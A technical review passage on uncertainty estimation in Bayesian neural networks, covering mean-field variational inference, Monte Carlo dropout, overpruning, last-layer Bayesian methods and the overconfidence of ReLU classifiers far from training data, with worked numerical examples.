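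If the posterior is Gaussian, 1/s² + c is the weight's diagonal entry in the precision matrix (the inverse of the posterior's covariance matrix), and the best mean-field variance is one over that entry. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) point out in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* that this is the variance the weight would have if all the other weights were known, a result they credit to earlier work by Turner and Sahani. This variance is never larger than the weight's actual posterior variance, and it is smaller whenever the weight is correlated with others.

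The difference can be large. Suppose two hidden units always have the same output, so the data constrain only the sum of their output weights. With s = 1 and c = 1,000 for each, the true posterior standard deviation of each weight is 0.71, because a fall in one can offset a rise in the other. Independent Gaussians can't represent this offset, so the best mean-field fit gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.032, about a twentieth of the true value.

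Using the divergence in the other direction, KL(p ‖ q), would match each weight's variance exactly, but it requires averages over the true posterior, which nobody can compute. A high ELBO doesn't guarantee the right spreads. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (2023) describes Gaussian posteriors for which q makes every variance too small by the same constant factor, yet the gap in entropy per weight between q and the posterior shrinks towards zero as the number of weights grows. For Gaussians this gap equals the divergence that training minimises, so the ELBO per weight can be almost optimal even when every spread is too narrow.

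The posterior of a real network isn't Gaussian. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the function unchanged, so the posterior has many peaks, which a mean-field Gaussian can't represent separately. This may matter little, since these peaks describe the same functions. The formula is best read as a guide to the spread around one peak.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step, to keep the network from relying too heavily on any of them. It is normally switched off for prediction. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving it on, running the network many times on the same input, and using the variance of the outputs as a measure of model uncertainty. This method, called Monte Carlo dropout, needs no extra weights and works with networks already trained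 with dropout.

"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) argues that dropout training is itself variational inference. Here q isn't Gaussian, because all the weights leaving a hidden unit either keep their trained values, with probability p, or are zero together. Weight decay serves as the complexity cost. The total predictive variance is the variance between runs of the trained network with different units dropped, plus a noise variance. The noise variance isn't learned from the residuals. It equals 2Nλ/(pl²), where N is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of weight decay, and l is the prior's length-scale.

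Unlike the mean-field spread, the dropout spread does not shrink with more data unless the trained weight changes. A unit with output 1 and an output weight of 2 contributes either 2 or 0 to the prediction. If p is 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.6. Four times as much data would halve the spread of a well-determined weight in a mean-field network, but if the trained weight is still 2, dropout still gives 0.6. Dropout can also give too little spread where there are no data. The output weight of the unit max(0, x − 3) receives no gradient from the data, so weight decay takes it to zero, and dropping the unit then has no effect. The unit therefore adds no uncertainty at x = 10, and any widening there has to come from units that are active among the data.

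Researchers disagree about whether dropout training is variational. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, showed that the divergence Gal and Ghahramani meant to minimise is undefined, because dropout puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, and a continuous posterior gives any such set a probability of zero. Two known repairs are to replace each point with a very narrow Gaussian or to restrict all weights to a fine grid. Hron and colleagues proved that, after subtracting a constant that grows to infinity, both lead to the same limit, which they called the quasi-KL divergence. Training is unchanged, but the objective no longer bounds the log evidence, so it may be a poor guide for choosing the prior.

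A related method, variational Gaussian dropout, multiplies the weights by Gaussian noise. Its prior is uniform in log|w|, so it can't be normalised. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) showed that the posterior generally can't be normalised either, so q has no proper posterior to approximate. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) proposes a different prior that is consistent with Gaussian dropout at a fixed dropout rate.

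In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues go further and call Monte Carlo dropout essentially non-Bayesian. They fitted a model with ten weights to data from a known function. Dropout can produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions from ten weights, and the true one wasn't among them, so dropout gave it a probability of zero. This objection seems weaker than it sounds, because a Gaussian also gives any single function a probability of zero, although with a positive density, and a prediction depends on whether some of the functions come close to the true one. Their more serious objection is that the alternative functions are just the trained one with some weights deleted, and the user sets the dropout rate by hand, so the spread may have little to do with what the data leave undetermined.

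*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) notes that the dropout objective isn't strictly an ELBO, but still treats dropout as a variational family and compares its predictions with those of the exact posterior.

### Units that training switches off

A weight can have a wide spread that doesn't affect the network's output. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) trained a mean-field network with 50 hidden units on a standard data set of Boston house prices. In 39 of the units, the output weight had a narrow distribution close to zero and the distributions of all the incoming weights exactly matched the prior, so these units had no influence on the predictions. They call this overpruning.

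The complexity cost explains this. The Boston data have 13 input variables, so each hidden unit has 13 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, leaving out biases. Suppose that s = 1 and that a useful unit needs τ = 0.1 for all 14 weights. Even with means of zero, these weights add 14 × 1.8, or about 25, to the complexity cost. If the output weight instead has a mean of zero and τ = 0.01, it adds 4.1, and the 13 incoming weights can return to the prior and add nothing, because their values no longer affect the output. Switching the unit off in this way lowers the complexity cost by about 21, so training keeps the unit only if it improves the expected log-likelihood by more than that. Returning the output weight to the prior as well would remove the last 4.1, but the unit would then add random noise to the predictions at the training inputs.

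The same thing can happen to the unit max(0, x − 3), whose incoming weights were held fixed above. If those weights are free to return to the prior, some draws move the kink below 1, where there are data. The widely spread output weight then adds noise to the fit, so training favours shrinking that weight towards zero. The standard deviation of 7 at x = 10 would largely disappear.

Hinton and van Camp had run into an extreme case. When they applied the full complexity penalty from the start, their network quickly made all its weights almost uninformative and predicted the average for every input. They avoided this by starting at 5% of the penalty and raising it in steps to 100%. This gave a useful network, but the useless solution still had the lower total loss, which they called a serious embarrassment for the principle or for their method. The problem was therefore in the objective as well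 as in gradient descent getting stuck at a bad solution.

Trippe and Turner reached a similar conclusion with simulated data. They drew a network with 50 hidden units from the prior, generated 5, 25 or 100 data points from it, and started training at the true weights with very small spreads. Units still switched off, though fewer did with more data. With only a few data points, the true posterior would be very wide for most of the output weights, but the mean-field fit concentrated many of them tightly around zero. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues note in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) that the problem grows with the number of surplus units.

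Some researchers consider this behaviour useful. Blundell and colleagues removed 95% of the weights from a trained digit classifier, choosing those whose means were smallest relative to their spreads, and the test error rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%. Trippe and Turner suspect that such results are partly a symptom of overpruning. In their Boston network, predictions even for the training data became slightly worse late in training, while the ELBO continued to improve.

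If every weight has the same fixed τ and only the means are trained, units can't switch off in this way, because the output weight can't become precise. Trippe and Turner compared this simpler method with mean-field training on six small regression data sets, testing on held-out data from the same source. The fixed spread gave a better average log-likelihood on four of them, but the only large difference was on a data set about yachts (−0.70 against −1.00). Gaussians with correlations between the weights in each layer did worse than mean-field on all six, although the difference on one was negligible. Trippe and Turner had to train these Gaussians without a technique that reduces noise in the gradients, which may account for some of the gap.

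## How spread in the weights becomes wider predictions away from the data

The same spread in a weight can change one prediction a lot and another very little, depending on the input. A straight-line model is the clearest example because Bayes' rule gives its exact posterior.

### A line with an uncertain slope

Suppose we use Bayesian linear regression to fit a line ax + b to 21 measurements at evenly spaced inputs from −1 to 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the slope a and intercept b have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

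Put the input and a constant into a vector **x** = (x, 1). The posterior over (a, b) is Gaussian, with covariance matrix

Σ = (XᵀX/σ² + I)⁻¹,

where X has one row (xᵢ, 1) for each measurement, and the identity matrix I comes from the priors. The height of the line at x then has variance **x**ᵀΣ**x**, and the predictive variance with noise is **x**ᵀΣ**x** + σ².

The squares of the 21 inputs add up to 7.7 and the inputs themselves add up to zero. The matrix in brackets therefore has 7.7/0.01 + 1 = 771 for the slope, 21/0.01 + 1 = 2,101 for the intercept, and zeros elsewhere. The slope has a posterior standard deviation of √(1/771) = 0.036, the intercept has one of 0.022, and the predictive variance is

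0.01 + 1/2,101 + x²/771.

| Input | Variance from noise | Variance of the line's height | Predictive standard deviation | Same under maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0005 | 0.102 | about 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.0100 | 0.0329 | 0.207 | about 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.1302 | 0.374 | about 0.1 |

An error of 0.036 in the slope moves the line by 0.036 at x = 1 and by 0.36 at x = 10, so the variance from the slope grows with the square of the distance from x = 0. Nearly all of the predictive variance at x = 0 is noise, but at x = 10 more than 90% of it comes from uncertainty in the slope.

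Mean-field inference gives the same band here. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that in linear regression the mean-field means always match the posterior means, so only the variances can be wrong. The variances are correct when the precision matrix is diagonal, as it is here because the inputs are centred on zero. If all the inputs were shifted to one side, the slope and intercept would be correlated and the mean-field band would differ from the exact one.

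### Why a widening band can still miss

The formula for Σ contains the inputs and the noise level but no measured outputs. If the noise level is known, one can calculate the band's width before measuring any outputs, so the width can't reflect how well a line fits the data.

Suppose the measurements come from y = sin x, which is almost straight between −1 and 1. The fitted line has an average slope of 0.893 and stays within 0.052 of the curve there. That is about half the noise, so the bend would be hard to detect from 21 noisy measurements. The band is the same as before because the inputs are the same.

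| Input | Line's prediction | sin x | Predictive standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.109 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 0.116 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 0.91 | 0.125 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 4.47 | −0.96 | 0.207 | 26 |
| 10 | 8.93 | −0.54 | 0.374 | 25 |

The band is already badly wrong at x = 2, though still better than the maximum likelihood band, which would miss by about 95 standard deviations at x = 10. The ratio of error to band width settles near 25 because both end up growing in proportion to distance. If the truth were x² and the model continued in a straight line, the error would grow with the square of the distance and the ratio would increase without limit.

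More data from the same range would make this worse. With 100 measurements at each of the 21 inputs, the standard deviation at x = 10 falls from 0.374 to 0.106. The error is still about 9.5, which is now 89 standard deviations. The extra measurements reduce the uncertainty about the slope, but the model still assigns zero probability to every shape other than a line.

The model also has no test for whether an input is new. Suppose someone takes ten measurements at x = −1 and ten at x = 1, with none in between. The line's height then has a standard deviation of 0.022 at x = 0, where there are no data, and 0.032 at x = 1, where there are ten measurements. The band is narrowest at the average of the inputs, even if no one has measured there. It widens beyond the edge of the data because small differences in slope are multiplied by the distance from that average. Inputs far from the average are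 usually far from the data too, but the two distances are not the same.

### From a line to a network

A network isn't linear in its weights, but it is nearly linear for small changes to them. Let μ be the mean weights and d the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, evaluated at μ. Then

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, μ) + dᵀ(w − μ),

and if the weights have covariance Σ, the output has variance dᵀΣd. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use this approximation, which they trace to MacKay. For the straight line d is just (x, 1), and the formula is exact.

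A network with one hidden unit computes v·max(0, ux + b). If its weights vary independently around means of u = 1, b = 0 and v = 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.03, then for positive x the gradient at the means is x with respect to v, 2x with respect to u and 2 with respect to b. The output variance is the sum of the squared gradients times the weight variance, or 0.03² × (5x² + 4), so the output's standard deviation grows from 0.09 at x = 1 to 0.67 at x = 10.

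The same reasoning covers larger ReLU networks. Beyond its last kink the network is a straight line whose slope and intercept depend on all the weights, so the variance of its height is

x² Var(slope) + 2x Cov(slope, intercept) + Var(intercept).

Far enough from the data, the x² term dominates, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to distance, as it did for the fitted line. The prediction also grows in proportion to distance. Because the two grow together, a classifier's confidence is limited far from the data.

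The linear approximation can miss some of the spread. Suppose a unit has an incoming weight of −0.1 ± 0.1 and no bias. At x = 10, the input to its ReLU has mean −1 and standard deviation 1. At the mean weight the unit is off, so its gradient is zero and it adds nothing to dᵀΣd. But about one draw in six turns it on, and the true standard deviation of its output is 0.26. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) describes a method that avoids this error by computing the mean and variance of a ReLU's output directly, assuming that its input is Gaussian. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) derives the exact output distribution of a Bayesian ReLU layer. Drawing complete sets of weights and running the network with each set also captures the missed spread, but requires many runs.

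The variance grows quadratically when the network has a finite number of kinks. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, considered infinitely many. They place ReLU units at regular intervals from zero outwards and give each an independent random output weight whose variance is proportional to the spacing. As the spacing shrinks, the variance at x approaches s²x³/3, where s² sets the overall scale, so doubling the distance multiplies the variance by eight instead of four. The growth is faster because moving outwards keeps passing new kinks, each of which adds another uncertain change of slope.

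They propose adding this extra variance to a network that is already trained. The mean prediction stays the same, and so does the band near the data, as long as the added variance is negligible there. That condition also limits how wide the band can become farther out. Since the variance is cubic, the added standard deviation at x = 10 is always about 32 times the one at x = 1. If the added standard deviation stays below the noise of 0.1 at the edge of the data, it can reach only about 3.2 at x = 10, whereas the error in the x² example was 81.

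### Why tanh networks level off

The function tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, so a tanh unit far from the data gives nearly the same output whatever its exact incoming weights are. If tanh replaces the ReLU in the one-unit network, with the same means and spreads, the gradient with respect to u becomes 2x(1 − tanh² x). This gradient shrinks towards zero at large x because the factor in brackets falls exponentially while x grows only linearly. The spread in the prediction then comes almost entirely from the spread of v, multiplied by an output close to 1.

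| Input | Standard deviation with ReLU | Standard deviation with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 0.030 |

In this example, the tanh band is narrower at x = 10 than at x = 1. If a unit's incoming weight could be positive or negative, the unit's output far from the data would approach −1 in some draws and 1 in others, and the band would be wider there than near the data. In both cases the band eventually stops growing, as it does in any network whose last hidden layer has bounded outputs and whose output weights have a finite spread.

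Gal and Ghahramani found that the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout kept growing away from the data with ReLU units but stayed bounded with tanh units. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, then predicted later values. They plotted the tanh band at eight times its standard deviation to make it visible. None of the models continued the seasonal cycle. At one distant point, ordinary dropout confidently predicted a value that made no sense. Monte Carlo dropout with ReLU units was just as wrong about the mean, but its uncertainty band was wide. For the tanh networks, changing the dropout probability from 0.1 to 0.2 made almost no difference to the final uncertainty.

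Classifiers can level off too. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), the predicted probabilities of tanh networks settled at around 0.8 far from the data instead of approaching 1.

An uncertainty band that keeps growing away from the data can be a disadvantage. *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (2015) is about finding the best settings for a resource-intensive process, using a model's uncertainty to help decide which settings to try next. With ReLU units, the uncertainty could become extremely large, so the search spent too many trials exploring. The paper therefore used tanh units, and suggested using tanh only in the last hidden layer when the function being optimized may be less smooth. This suits the paper's problem because the search stays within fixed bounds, but it doesn't justify choosing tanh for predictions far outside the training range.

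Within such a box, tanh may not be better than ReLU in general. *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (2023) compared tanh and ReLU networks using HMC. Functions drawn from the tanh networks were smoother and varied more, while those from the ReLU networks were jagged and stayed closer to the mean. Neither type was consistently better at finding the best settings.

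### A distribution over the last layer only

The final layer of a regression network is usually a linear model. Its inputs are the outputs φ(x) of the last hidden layer, known as features, and its prediction is wᵀφ(x). If only w is random and all earlier weights are fixed, the network is Bayesian linear regression with φ(x) in place of **x**, and the predictive variance is exactly

φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x) + σ².

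This is called a Bayesian last layer. *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* obtains one by training the whole network to a MAP estimate, then replacing the output layer with a Bayesian linear regression on the features. The computation grows linearly with the number of measurements, rather than cubically as in an exact Gaussian process, so the method is practical for much larger data sets.

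Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, train the features and the last-layer distribution together. If q(w) is a Gaussian with mean m and covariance S, a training example contributes

log N(y | mᵀφ, σ²) − φᵀSφ / 2σ²

to the ELBO, where N is the Gaussian density. The first term is the log-likelihood at the mean weights, and the second penalises spread in the prediction at that example. Neither needs random draws, so training has less noise in its gradients than Bayes by Backprop, and one run of the network gives both the prediction and its variance. For fixed features, S can match the true posterior covariance exactly, including correlations between weights. The extra cost is quadratic in the number of last-layer features, which is small next to the rest of a typical network.

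On four of six standard regression data sets, the last-layer method had a better test likelihood than a MAP network, although the difference was small on all but one. Bayes by Backprop, which treats every weight as random, did better than the last-layer method on four of the six. These benchmarks don't specifically test extrapolation, so they provide little evidence about the predictive band beyond the edge of the data.

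Fixing the earlier weights removes part of the spread in the predictions. In the one-unit ReLU network above, keeping only v random lowers the standard deviation at x = 10 from 0.67 to 0.30. In the tanh version, it barely changes the standard deviation at that point, because almost all of the spread there comes from v.

### Features must change outside the data

A last-layer band depends on x only through the features φ(x). If a new input has the same features as a training input, it gets the same band, however far apart the two inputs are.

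If we replace x in the straight-line example with a feature that equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, the standard deviation at x = 10 falls from 0.374 to 0.109, the same as at x = 1. A ReLU network can build this feature as x − max(0, x − 1). The feature equals x at every training input, so the likelihood, the ELBO and the posterior over the last-layer weights do not change.

Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, found this problem in practice, mainly in gaps between data. With weight decay, the learned features hardly varied in the gap, because more variation requires larger weights and doesn't improve the fit. Without weight decay, some training runs produced features that varied there, but most did not. Maximising the marginal likelihood, which averages over the last layer while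 training the features, didn't solve the problem either. In one comparison, two networks had nearly the same test likelihood, the usual score, although only one was uncertain in the gap.

Their remedy is to attach several extra linear outputs to the same features during training. Every output has to fit the data, and an additional training term favors outputs that extrapolate differently from one another. The features then have to support more than one extrapolation, and the Bayesian last layer can spread its probability over those extrapolations.

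Another approach is to require that distant inputs have distant features. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) assumes that two inputs a distance D apart always have features at least cD apart, for some constant c. An input at distance D from the nearest training input then has a model variance of at least

λ(cD − R)², once cD ≥ R,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the last-layer covariance and R is the length of the longest training feature vector. In the straight-line example, this gives a lower bound of 0.027 at x = 10, against an actual value of 0.130. The result guarantees that the variance eventually grows with distance, though not that it grows by the right amount, and more training data can make λ very small.

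The paper encourages this property by using a network whose layers add their outputs to their inputs, and applying spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. It also tries appending the raw input to the learned features, which guarantees that c is at least 1. In the example with the flat feature, the last layer then receives both the flat feature and x. Like the paired hidden units in the previous section, the two are identical at the training inputs, but at x = 10 they are very different, and the exact predictive standard deviation rises from 0.109 to about 6.4. Mean-field inference, which ignores the correlation between their weights, would give only 0.38.

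Whether 6.4 is reasonable depends on the true function, and the standard normal priors had a large part in setting it. Fiedler and Lucia (2023), in *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, show precisely where the prior comes in. They assume a flat prior on the intercept, which makes almost no difference in practice. To find the model variance at a new input, try to write its features as a weighted sum of the training features, with weights νᵢ that add up to 1. Call whatever the sum can't reproduce e. The variance is then

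σ² × (smallest possible value of Σνᵢ² + α|e|²), where α = s²/σ²

and s is the prior standard deviation of the weights.

For the straight line, predicting the output at x = 10 from inputs between −1 and 1 takes large positive and negative weights. Their squares add up to 13.0, and multiplying by the noise variance of 0.01 gives 0.130, as in the first table. For the unit max(0, x − 3) from the previous section, almost all of the output at x = 10 remains in e, so the prior alone determines the unit's contribution to the band.

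Training data help little in choosing α, because training features are trivially combinations of themselves. Fiedler and Lucia therefore train the network first, then choose α to maximise the likelihood of separate validation data. They tested this on a simulated function with one input and two outputs, using layers of 20 tanh units and test data that included inputs outside the training range. The table gives the average log predictive density, where higher is better.

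| Method | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian last layer, α from training data | 0.42 | −18.14 |
| Bayesian last layer, α from validation data | 0.41 | −1.83 |
| Linear regression on features of an ordinary network, α from training data | 0.29 | −19.20 |
| Same, α from validation data | 0.29 | −1.95 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.00 | −2.30 |

Choosing α on validation data mattered far more than how the features were trained. It barely changed the score on the training data, so the improvement must come from validation points whose features the training data didn't cover. The comparison with Bayes by Backprop is also uneven, because that network received no such adjustment. When both methods used only the training data, the Bayes by Backprop network, which has a distribution over every weight, did much better on the test data, scoring −2.30 against −18.14.

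## Classifiers far from the data: certainty under one set of weights, a ceiling under many

A regression network trained by maximum likelihood with a constant noise level predicts the same uncertainty at x = 10 as among its training data. A ReLU classifier is usually worse, because its predicted uncertainty shrinks as the input moves away from the training data.

Suppose a network chooses between two classes from a single input x. It outputs a score f(x) and gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))), the logistic function of the score. The network's confidence is the probability of the more likely class. If the outermost linear piece of the score is 2x − 1, the confidence is 0.73 at x = 1, 0.993 at x = 3, and within about six parts in a billion of 1 at x = 10. Each unit increase in x multiplies the odds of the first class by e², or about 7.4, whether or not there are any data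 in that range.

### Why confidence tends to 1

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that nearly every ReLU classifier behaves like this in nearly every direction. With K classes, the network outputs K scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by dividing each exp(f_k) by the sum of all K exponentials. The proof follows an input αx as α grows, so that the input moves outwards along a ray from the origin:

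1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is linear, f_k(x) = v_k·x + a_k. The regions are convex, so if the ray left a region and later came back, the whole stretch in between would have to lie in that region too. The ray therefore visits each region at most once, and it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
2. In that last region, the gap between the scores of classes k and j is α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j). If a single class has the largest value of v·x, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
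3. The probability of the leading class is 1 divided by (1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes). Each exponential shrinks to zero, so the probability tends to 1.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical slopes v in any region. Hein and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a normally trained network would break this condition unless its output were constant. The exceptional directions are those in which two classes tie for the largest v·x, and a randomly chosen direction has probability zero of being one of them. The leading class is the one whose score rises fastest in the last region. That region may contain no training data, in which case training doesn't check whether the class is right there.

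Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved the same result for scaling only one input variable, provided that in the last region every score depends on that variable and no two scores depend on it equally. They had medical records in mind, where a laboratory value entered in the wrong units, for example, could move a patient far outside the training data.

### Dividing the scores by a constant

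Temperature scaling is a common correction for overconfident classifiers. After training, it divides all the scores by one constant T, usually chosen to maximise the likelihood of held-out data. This can help a lot with inputs like the training data, but if the top score's lead over the others grows without limit, it still does so after division by T.

With T = 2, the confidence in the example falls from 0.993 to 0.924 at x = 3, but at x = 10 it is still 0.9999. Reducing it to 0.6 at x = 10 would take a T of about 47, which would also lower the confidence at x = 3 to 0.53. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because the most distant inputs have the highest confidence.

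Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change of architecture can remove the problem, and they give an example of one that doesn't have it. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each score is a sum of bumps centred on the training inputs x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l a_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²).

Far from all the training inputs, every bump is close to zero. The K scores are then almost equal, and each class gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training input satisfies

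r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A measures how much the coefficients of any two classes differ, summed over the training inputs. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, a distance of 2.64 brings every probability within 0.01 of one tenth. Since the condition depends only on the nearest training input, it also covers the middle of a gap, if the gap is wide enough. An RBF network would be just as uncertain at a distant input where the linear continuation happened to be right.

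### Images can't move outwards forever

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much protection this limit gives by multiplying images of uniform random noise by a growing factor until an ordinary network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object), 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds) and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers).

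After the pixel values were clipped to the permitted range, each network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. These images were valid but mostly blank, because a factor of 8.1 puts about 88% of the values at the maximum.

Ordinary noise images produce less overconfidence. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 82.5% on smoothed noise and 94.9% on real test images, and the MNIST network had 46.3% and 99.1%. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern for OOD inputs across eight image and text data sets. The easier it was to distinguish the new inputs from the training data, the closer the predictions usually came to a constant, which was roughly the best prediction one could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, this constant is the class frequencies in the training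 set, so confidence falls as predictions approach it.

Kang and colleagues trace this to the later layers, where unfamiliar images tended to produce weaker activity, so the network's constant bias terms dominated the output. Scaling up an input strengthens the activity instead. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the activity in every layer by 100. The two results are compatible, and which one matters depends on how an input differs from the training data.

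The pattern also has exceptions within the pixel range. Digits altered to mislead the network moved its predictions away from the constant. Adding speckled noise to photographs of faces did the same for a network trained to predict age. Its predicted ages rose with the noise, so Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

### Training on noise images

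Hein and colleagues also changed the training so that half of every batch consists of noise images, which are blurred versions of either random pixels or training images with their pixels shuffled. For each noise image, they add the logarithm of its highest class probability to the loss. This term is smallest when all the classes are equally likely. A stronger version searches around each noise image, changing pixel values by up to 0.3, for the variant with the highest confidence, and penalises the confidence on that variant instead.

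The table gives the mean confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks, in percent. Complete uncertainty would be 10%.

| Images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on the most confident nearby noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
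| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Classrooms | 73.8 | 73.5 | 74.5 |

Training on noise did not reduce accuracy, since the test errors were 8.9%, 8.9% and 8.4%. It also lowered the confidence on house numbers, which the networks had never seen. It did not lower the confidence on CIFAR-100 or the classrooms, whose images are structured more like the training images.

These are still ReLU networks, so the theorem still applies. The stronger version of the training raised the factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10. It raised the factor to 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

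*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) avoids the problem by changing the architecture. It combines the classifier with a second network that estimates whether the input comes from the training distribution. The combined confidence provably falls as the input moves away from the data, and the method doesn't need a distribution over the weights.

### Dividing the score by something that grows

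A distribution over the weights has much the same effect as dividing the score by a number that grows with distance from the data. Kristiadi and colleagues showed this for two classes, using the previous section's linear approximation, in which the network's output has variance v(x) = dᵀΣd.

If the weights are Gaussian, the linear approximation makes the score Gaussian too, with mean f(x, μ) and variance v(x). The prediction is the average of the logistic function over this Gaussian, and that average has no exact formula. The cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, Φ, has nearly the same S shape, and Φ(a√(π/8)) has the same slope at zero as the logistic function. Averaging Φ over a Gaussian gives another Φ exactly. Replacing the logistic function by Φ, averaging and then changing back gives a predicted probability of about logistic(z), where

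z(x) = f(x, μ) / √(1 + (π/8) v(x)).

This replacement is called the probit approximation. If the weights have no spread, v is zero and z is the ordinary score. Otherwise, the mean score and the square root of v both grow in proportion to distance in the last linear region, so their ratio approaches a constant.

If the slope in the example has a Gaussian distribution with mean 2 and the intercept stays fixed at −1, the variance of the score is x² times the variance of the slope.

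| Input | Confidence with a fixed slope | Slope variance 1 | Slope variance 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.592 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.913 | 0.659 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.681 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.689 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.960 | 0.690 |

A slope variance of 1 puts the ceiling at about 0.96, which is still very high for an input unlike anything in the training data. A variance of 16 lowers the ceiling to about 0.69, but it also lowers the confidence at x = 3 from 0.993 to 0.659. A confidence of 0.659 is far too low if there are plenty of data at x = 3 and the network classifies them correctly.

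Far enough from the data, each draw of the slope gives the first class a probability close to 1 if the slope is positive and close to 0 if it is negative. The averaged probability therefore tends to the share of draws with a positive slope, which is its ceiling. For a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, this share is 0.977, and the probit approximation is off by about 0.017. With a variance of 16, the share is 0.691 and the approximation is almost exact.

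Ulmer and Cinà proved something similar for any finite set of ReLU networks, including ensembles and draws from a variational distribution. As one input variable grows, each network's prediction settles, and so do four common measures of uncertainty computed from the whole set. They conclude that these methods can't reliably identify out-of-distribution inputs. That conclusion seems too strong, because the measures may settle at a high level of uncertainty if the networks disagree. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the level depends on the diversity of the networks.

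### The two theorems

Kristiadi and colleagues prove one bound for a Gaussian over all the weights and another for a Gaussian over the last layer only. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance of the weights in the direction where they vary least. As the input moves outwards along any ray, the limit of the confidence is at most

- logistic(‖u‖ / (s_J √(πλ/8))) if all the weights are random,
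- logistic(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)) if only the last layer is random.

In the bound for all the weights, u is the slope of the mean network in the last region, and s_J is the smallest singular value of the matrix of derivatives of u with respect to the weights. This singular value measures how strongly the slope responds to the weights in the direction where it responds least. In the bound for the last layer, μ is the vector of mean last-layer weights.

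Far enough from the data, z depends only on the ratio of the slope to its spread, and the proof uses standard inequalities to bound this ratio for all directions at once. Both theorems rely on the probit approximation. Only the theorem for all the weights also needs the linear approximation, because the score is already exactly linear in the last-layer weights.

If the network has no bias terms, the confidence in the last region rises towards its limit from below. With bias terms, it can exceed the limit first. If the score in the example were 2x + 1 and the slope variance 1, the confidence would be 0.965 at x = 10 and then fall towards its limit of 0.960.

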